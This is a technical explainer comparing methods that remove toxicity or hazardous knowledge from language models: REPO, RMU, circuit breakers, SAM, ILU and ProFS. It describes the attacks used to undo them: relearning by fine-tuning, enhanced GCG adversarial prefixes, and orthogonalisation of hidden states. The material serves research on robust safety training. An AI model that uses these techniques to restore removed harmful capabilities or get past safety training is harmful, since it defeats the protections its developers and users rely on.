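$$L_{\text{dom}}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s|}\Big(-d\log q_t-(1-d)\log(1-q_t)\Big)\right],$$

where $s$ is a prompt with one of its continuations, and $d$ is 1 if that continuation is toxic and 0 if it isn't.

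On its own, this loss would let the language model defeat the discriminator by giving every token the same useless hidden state. A second loss prevents this by holding the model's behaviour steady on the non-toxic texts $s_+$:

$$L_{\text{retain}}=\mathbb{E}_{s_+}\left[\frac{1}{|s_+|}\sum_{t=1}^{|s_+|}\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{t}\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{t}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi^t$ is the probability a model gives each possible next token after the first $t$ tokens. The loss is zero when the trained model and the reference model assign the same probabilities throughout the text.

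The language model's weights $\theta$ and the discriminator's weights $\phi$ then have opposing objectives:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\alpha L_{\text{retain}}-(1-\alpha)L_{\text{dom}},\qquad \min_{\phi}\;L_{\text{dom}}.$$

For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number $h$, which is 2 for a toxic token and 0 for a harmless one, and the discriminator computes $q=\sigma(h-1)$. It gives the toxic token a 73% probability of being toxic and the harmless one 27%, so its loss is 0.313. The gradient that lowers this loss would move the two values of $h$ further apart. REPO reverses that gradient, which moves them together. Once they are equal, the discriminator can do no better than give both tokens 50%, and its loss rises to $\log 2$, or 0.693. The retain loss keeps the harmless token's value near 0, so the toxic token's value should change most.

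In each training step, the software runs both texts of every pair in a batch through the model. It computes the retain loss on the non-toxic texts and the discriminator's loss on both. It then updates the discriminator to lower its own loss. Finally, it updates the language model using the gradient of the retain loss and the reversed gradient of the discriminator's loss.

Anyone reproducing REPO should check how the code uses $\alpha$, because the paper's formula applies it to the retain loss, while the appendix defines it as the weight on the discriminator's loss. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for the GPT-2 models, so erasure had either four times or a quarter of the retain loss's weight.

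### Why matching hidden states should change the text

The model's last step computes each token's score from the final hidden state $h$ with a fixed linear formula, $z=Wh+b$. Identical hidden states therefore produce identical next-token probabilities. If the hidden states after toxic text matched those after polite text, the model would continue both in the same way.

In the invented model from the first section, a penalty on harsh words cut the probability of "idiot" to 5% but left the hostility number at 3. Lowering that number to 0.5 would also cut the probability to 5%, without adding a penalty that training on a customer's support tickets could weaken. A probe that looks for values above 1.5 would no longer find any.

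Real training only approximates this. The discriminator classifies tokens one at a time and doesn't compare the two texts of a pair position by position. The model can therefore defeat it by making toxic tokens look like non-toxic tokens in general, without matching a particular insult to its polite counterpart. A discriminator with 16 hidden units may also miss differences that a larger one would detect. The two losses also conflict, because predicting text well requires distinguishing an insult from a compliment.

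REPO's formulas also do almost nothing to directly lower the chance that the model starts an insult, because both texts begin with the same prompt. These models read from left to right, so the hidden states of the prompt's tokens are the same in both texts and the discriminator can't separate them. The model predicts the first word of the continuation from the last of those states, and the retain loss holds that prediction near the original. REPO should therefore mainly change what the model writes once the text already contains something toxic.

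The results on GPT-2 small are consistent with this. REPO raised the model's perplexity on the toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8. Many of the challenge prompts are hostile, so this kind of change can lower the scores on them a lot. A developer who worries about unprovoked abuse should also test REPO on harmless prompts.

### Which parts of REPO matter

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with several simpler objectives. The table gives Perspective's mean toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts and perplexity on WikiText-2.

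| Objective | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.512 | 28.0 |
| Retain loss alone | 0.445 | 45.8 |
| SURE | 0.375 | 34.0 |
| REPO with a linear discriminator | 0.240 | 28.3 |
| REPO | 0.191 | 28.2 |

SURE, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, also trains a model against a discriminator, but its purpose is to make image classifiers forget particular examples. REPO adapts the idea to text by using pairs that share a prompt and applying the discriminator to every token.

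The retain-loss row uses ordinary training on GPT-2's own non-toxic continuations, whereas REPO's retain loss compares the model's predictions with the reference model's. REPO's version would do nothing on its own, because it is already zero at the start of training. The row shows that ordinary training on this text isn't enough to detoxify the model and makes it worse at predicting Wikipedia. The paper's text gives the resulting perplexity as 34, but the table lists that figure for SURE.

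REPO reduced toxicity much more than SURE did and hardly affected perplexity. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the new retain loss rather than the other changes.

With a linear discriminator, REPO scored about the same as NPO, which reached 0.24 on this model. A linear classifier evidently could not detect some of the difference between toxic and non-toxic tokens. The researchers did not try a discriminator larger than the two-layer one, so a larger one may detect more of that difference.

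They also tried averaging hidden states over short segments before passing them to the discriminator. On a sample prompt, the changes then spread across many tokens instead of staying on the toxic ones, and the balance between toxicity and fluency got worse.

REPO scores 0.21 on GPT-2 small in the main results and 0.191 in the ablations. If two runs of the same method can differ by 0.02, REPO's 0.03 lead over NPO in the main results is modest.

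### Whether the toxicity is really gone

The case for REPO depends on it erasing toxicity from the model, but the researchers did not fit new probes after REPO training. They used a probe fitted to the original model to choose which neurons to examine. REPO changed those neurons more than DPO or NPO did, but that doesn't show whether a new probe could still find toxicity elsewhere in the model.

Toxicity could still return after training with the discriminator, which reads only the last layer's output. Earlier layers can keep representing toxicity as long as it isn't detectable in that output. The researchers also found that the key and value vectors most aligned with toxicity had cosine similarities very close to 1 with their original versions, as they did after DPO and NPO.

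Two of the tests leave the detoxified model's weights unchanged, so the model can't learn anything new from them. The first, orthogonalisation, finds the average difference between the original and detoxified models' hidden states on toxic text, then removes that direction at each layer while the detoxified model runs. The second, enhanced GCG, searches for a string of tokens that, when placed before the prompt, makes the detoxified model's hidden states resemble the original model's.

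| Model | Method | Before | After orthogonalisation | After enhanced GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | REPO | 0.206 | 0.308 | 0.208 |
| GPT-2 medium | DPO | 0.224 | 0.315 | 0.660 |
| GPT-2 medium | NPO | 0.230 | 0.335 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-2B | REPO | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| Gemma-2B | DPO | 0.244 | 0.248 | 0.269 |

REPO resisted hostile prompts extremely well. On GPT-2 medium, DPO's score rose above the untrained model's 0.513, while REPO's barely moved.

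Orthogonalisation, however, reversed 33% of REPO's toxicity reduction on GPT-2 medium, about the same as DPO's 31%. If REPO had removed the model's ability to produce toxic text, removing one direction from each layer shouldn't have reversed a third of the reduction. On Gemma-2B neither method lost much of its reduction, so the test can't distinguish them there.

The researchers didn't measure how well the models recognise toxicity after REPO either. Gemma-2B's MMLU score stayed level, but MMLU doesn't test this skill. If the models can still recognise toxicity, they must retain some information about it. The result would be useful to a developer either way, and the test requires few resources.

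REPO makes it hard for one small network to tell toxic tokens from non-toxic ones at one layer. This made GPT-2 medium more resistant to hostile prompts and somewhat more resistant to relearning, but the evidence does not support calling it "erasure".

### How RMU and circuit breakers failed

Two other methods that change hidden states, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) and circuit breakers, did badly in the same experiments. RMU pushes the hidden states of forget text towards a random vector and keeps those of retain text close to their original values. Researchers first used it to remove hazardous technical knowledge. Circuit breakers penalise the model when its hidden states on harmful text resemble the original model's. Neither method specifies what the model should write instead.

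RMU made GPT-2 small write largely unintelligible text after toxic prompts. The RMU-trained model's perplexity on toxic continuations was 2,080, compared with 18 for the original model and 71 for REPO. RMU also wasn't very effective at reducing toxicity, lowering GPT-2 medium's toxicity score only to 0.363.

Circuit breakers worked better on familiar prompts than on new ones. On GPT-2 medium's paired test set, they reduced the score from 0.281 to 0.120, close to REPO's 0.116. On RealToxicityPrompts they reached only 0.332, and on GPT-2 small they barely lowered the score, from 0.512 to 0.500. The paper also gives the original GPT-2 small's score on the paired test set as 0.4995, but its table lists 0.282, so that comparison is probably a mistake.

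These failures may be partly due to poor adaptation. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues took both methods from work on hazardous knowledge and applied them to small base models. They say they reproduced the methods faithfully, but settings that suit one task may not suit another, as with NPO on Gemma-2B. The contrast with REPO is still informative, because REPO moves toxic hidden states towards those of real polite text, which the model can already continue.

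### Weight distance as another explanation

REPO also changed the weights much more than DPO or NPO did, especially in the second half of the network. Siddiqui and colleagues found that how far the weights move predicts how well an image classifier resists relearning, so the larger change could account for some of REPO's advantage.

They measured the $L_2$ distance between the original and unlearned models, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If three weights change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the distance is 0.3. They also looked at linear mode connectivity, which is tested by averaging two models' weights in different proportions. If every mixture works about as well as the two models, they are linearly connected, and further training may easily undo the unlearning. If the mixtures work badly over some range of proportions, that suggests a barrier between the models.

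Siddiqui and colleagues used these findings to develop unlearning methods that regularise training in weight space, and they report that these methods resist relearning better than earlier ones. None of this work involved language models or toxicity.

The distance the weights move can't be the whole explanation. Swapping two neurons in an MLP, along with their key and value vectors, moves the weights but leaves the output exactly the same, so it can't have removed anything. Distance is useful only as a sign that training has changed something relevant.

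REPO's larger changes could come from its objective, as its developers argue, but they also used higher learning rates:

| Model | REPO | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.000002 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.000005 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

REPO's learning rate was 2 to 10 times as large as the other methods', and all the methods trained for the same number of passes on a given model. With common optimisers such as Adam, the learning rate largely determines how far the weights move in each step.

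The results for RMU and circuit breakers count against the simplest version of this explanation, because a high learning rate didn't make either method durable. RMU used the same learning rate as REPO on GPT-2 medium, yet ten toxic examples reversed two thirds of its small toxicity reduction. Circuit breakers used a rate ten times higher, and their toxicity score rose above the original model's. A high rate might still help when combined with a good objective, and DPO's rate may have been too low for it to benefit. To test this, researchers could train DPO at several higher rates until its weight distance matches REPO's, check that its text is still fluent, and rerun the relearning test.

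A more direct way to move the weights is to add noise. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes a model's weights with randomly initialised ones, which shrinks the old weights and perturbs them. Enough repetitions would turn the model back into an untrained one, so the developer has to balance slower relearning against lost abilities. None of the toxicity comparisons described here includes this method.

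### What REPO's developers say about its limits

In an appendix responding to objections, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues say they chose GPT-2 and Gemma-2B because small models made their detailed analysis of layers, tokens and neurons practical. They expect REPO to scale easily, since it needs only hidden states and a discriminator, and point out that RMU and circuit breakers were also first tested on smaller models.

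This explains why the heatmaps come from small models, but not why the toxicity scores do. A relearning test on an 8-billion-parameter model doesn't require heatmaps, and Yang and colleagues analysed every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. REPO plausibly works on larger models, but how well is unknown. It is also untested on instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use.

The REPO researchers respond to the objection that they used only Perspective by saying that it makes their results comparable with earlier papers, that REPO never trains against Perspective, and that changes inside the model are stronger evidence than another scorer would be. The first two points are reasonable, although the training pairs also depend indirectly on Jigsaw's labels. The third is weak because a change in a neuron doesn't show that a person would find the output less abusive.

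The ICML 2026 abstract for *REPO* still claims state-of-the-art robustness and precise edits to the neurons that encode toxicity. It doesn't mention new probes, a second scorer or larger models.

### Training against a simulated relearning step

The remaining unlearning methods add a requirement to an existing objective instead of replacing it. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) combines NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM).

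SAM asks the forget loss to stay low even after somebody changes the weights slightly:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\leq\rho}\;L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The vector $\delta$ is the change of length at most $\rho$ that undoes the most unlearning. Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1, but the worst such change raises the loss to 1.5 for one and 1.02 for the other. The two are equally good under ordinary NPO, but the second is better under SAM because further training would have to change those weights more to reverse the unlearning.

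Finding the worst change exactly would be too expensive, so SAM uses a single step in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta)\|}.$$

At each update, the software moves the weights by $\delta$, computes the gradient of the forget loss there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. Each update therefore computes the forget gradient twice. The researchers used $\rho=0.01$, because 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself.

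SAM was tested on Zephyr-7B-beta with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The scores below are the share of biology questions the model gets wrong, so higher is better. Random guessing gives 0.75, and the original model scores about 0.36.

| Relearning on forget text | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 20 examples, 1 pass | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 20 examples, 3 passes | 0.37 | 0.59 |
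| 60 examples, 1 pass | 0.37 | 0.45 |

SAM helped in every test, but mostly against small amounts of relearning. After 60 examples, the model with SAM had recovered about three quarters of the lost knowledge. Both versions had also lost a lot of general ability, answering 44% and 42% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with about 58% for the original model.

Fan and colleagues tried other ways to make the loss less sensitive to weight changes, including random noise and averaging the weights during training, which helped, but less than SAM. They found that RMU was easier to reverse than NPO with SAM, and suggest this is because RMU trains only three of the model's layers while relearning can change all of them.

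SAM's tests covered hazardous knowledge, news articles and the Harry Potter books, but not toxicity. A developer could add SAM to NPO or DPO without new data, since it works with any loss. It is an open question whether SAM would protect against relearning toxicity.

### Training for invariance to ordinary fine-tuning

SAM prepares for someone who trains on the forgotten material. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, were more concerned with ordinary customers. Their method, invariant LLM unlearning or ILU, adds a penalty based on a harmless fine-tuning dataset:

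$$\min_\theta\;L_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}L_{\text{ft}}(w\cdot\theta)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

$L_{\text{unlearn}}$ is an existing objective such as NPO with a retain loss, and $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the harmless data. In $w\cdot\theta$, a hypothetical multiplier $w$ scales the model's outputs. The penalty is zero when making the model slightly more or less confident in all its predictions would not reduce $L_{\text{ft}}$. The idea is that a model will shift less during fine-tuning if such a change would not improve its predictions. The penalty addresses only one of the many ways fine-tuning can change a model, so the case for ILU depends mainly on its results.

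Wang and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for the penalty, then fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-beta on six datasets until it performed well on each. They also ran a relearning test on 60 forget examples. Scores are again the share of WMDP questions the model answered wrongly, and the middle column averages the scores at three points during fine-tuning.

| Method | Before further training | During harmless fine-tuning | After 60 forget examples |
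|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | not given | 0.54 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | not given | 0.60 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

RMU produced the most forgetting at first but lost almost all of its advantage after further training, which is another reason not to pick a method by its score before that training. ILU prevented most of the relearning during harmless fine-tuning, including on five datasets that were not used for its penalty. Using three datasets for the penalty worked no better than using one, and using the forget text itself worked worse.

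The difference was larger for memorised news articles. After fine-tuning on a commonsense reasoning task, the NPO model's score for reproducing the articles word for word rose from 2.5 to 57.3, nearly the original 58.4, while the ILU model's score stayed at zero.

SAM did better than ILU against training on the forget text, but its benefit differed a lot between the two studies. Here, 60 examples lowered the score of NPO with SAM by only 0.02, compared with 0.29 in the study by Fan and colleagues, although both used one pass over the data and the same base model. Before relearning, Fan and colleagues' NPO model had unlearned much more and was more damaged, while the NPO model here still answered 57% of MMLU questions correctly. A weaker edit leaves less to recover, and the relearning settings may also have differed.

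On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ILU matched TAR, a method that simulates whole fine-tuning attacks during training. Both averaged 0.70 during harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.61 for NPO. Training took 124 hours with TAR, about two hours with ILU and 15 minutes with NPO.

ILU hasn't been tested on toxicity either, but it targets the risk that matters most to fine-tuning services. A developer could compute the penalty on a sample of typical customer data and then measure toxicity after training on different customer data.

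The retain text would need to be chosen carefully. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested its successor to RMU with two retain sets, Wikipedia text and harmless text from the same field as the hazardous text. The second setting is harder because the harmful and harmless text share many internal features. The preference pairs used for the toxicity results build on Wikipedia sentences, so they resemble the easier setting. Using news reports about hate crimes or friendly conversations full of swearing as retain text would be a harder test of whether a method can remove abuse without also removing harmless language that resembles it.

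### Removing toxic directions by editing the weights

In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) test ProFS (projection filter for subspaces) as a way to detoxify a model with one calculation instead of training. Its robustness is of a different kind from resistance to relearning.

For each layer to be edited, the method runs toxic and non-toxic texts through the model and subtracts each pair's hidden states. It then removes the average direction of the non-toxic hidden states from these differences, because that direction mostly represents punctuation and common words such as "the". Next, singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers, picks out the few directions along which the differences are largest. Finally, ProFS removes those directions from the layer's value vectors. For one toxic direction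 $u$ of length 1, each value vector $v$ becomes

$$v'=v-(u\cdot v)\,u.$$

In the two-neuron MLP from the section on what remains inside the model, the vector for "idiot" was (0, 1). If that is the toxic direction, the edit changes neuron 1's value vector from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and neuron 2's from (1, −1) to (1, 0). The MLP no longer raises the score of "idiot", but neuron 2 can no longer lower it either, so the edit removes anti-toxic effects along with toxic ones.

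The results depend heavily on which directions are chosen. In GPT-2 medium, the two strongest directions promoted swear words, but the next two were about general topics such as politics. Skipping the step that protects common words lowered toxicity to 9.9%, but it nearly tripled perplexity and turned the text into nonsense. Editing layers 15 to 24 worked well, while editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity from 48% to 75%.

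ProFS resembles the start of DPO training. In a simplified model where one weight matrix $W$ connects hidden states to token scores, Uppaal and colleagues show that DPO's first gradient is proportional to

$$-\sum_i\left(w_{y_i^+}(x_i^+)^\top-w_{y_i^-}(x_i^-)^\top\right),$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the hidden states for the preferred and toxic texts of pair $i$, and each $w_y$ is the output vector of the token $y$ that follows. This sum contains the toxic directions mixed with common-word directions and noise. DPO needs many pairs for the noise to average out, whereas ProFS filters it out directly, so the researchers call ProFS a denoised version of one DPO step.

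The derivation is loose because it drops terms that cancel only when the two hidden states are the same, and in that case their difference contains no toxic direction to find. The empirical evidence is more convincing. DPO's actual first gradients overlapped with the ProFS directions far more than random matrices did, and the overlap grew with the number of pairs. But DPO takes many more steps after the first, so this doesn't show that the two methods produce similar models.

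The table gives toxicity on the challenge prompts for GPT-2 medium, scored with Detoxify. The original model scores 48.0%.

| Training pairs | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47.9% | 40.7% |
| 50 | 47.4% | 30.6% |
| 500 | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 500, half with labels swapped | 51.4% | 28.2% |

With 50 pairs, ProFS cut toxicity by about a third and raised perplexity only from 29.7 to 31.4, while DPO had almost no effect. DPO's disadvantage may disappear with more data. Using the same scorer, model and source of pairs, Yang and colleagues lowered toxicity by 61% with DPO, compared with 44% for ProFS with 500 pairs. ProFS also reduced toxicity in four models of 6 to 7 billion parameters.

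Swapped labels hardly affect ProFS because it finds directions with large differences, regardless of their sign. For example, differences of (0, 2) and (0, −2) give the same direction. DPO uses the sign, so swapping half the labels made the model slightly more toxic than it was originally. ProFS's tolerance of swapped labels is useful when the data comes from moderators who disagree about what counts as abuse.

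ProFS does not protect against relearning, though. Swapped labels are errors in the data used to detoxify the model, while relearning happens afterwards and can change any weight, including the edited ones. Later training could write the toxic directions back into the value vectors, and ProFS leaves the attention components unedited. An edited Mistral-7B could still explain why slurs are harmful, which is useful but also means that the model retains the vocabulary. The edit to GPT-2 medium took 16 seconds, so following it with a relearning test on ten toxic examples would be easy.
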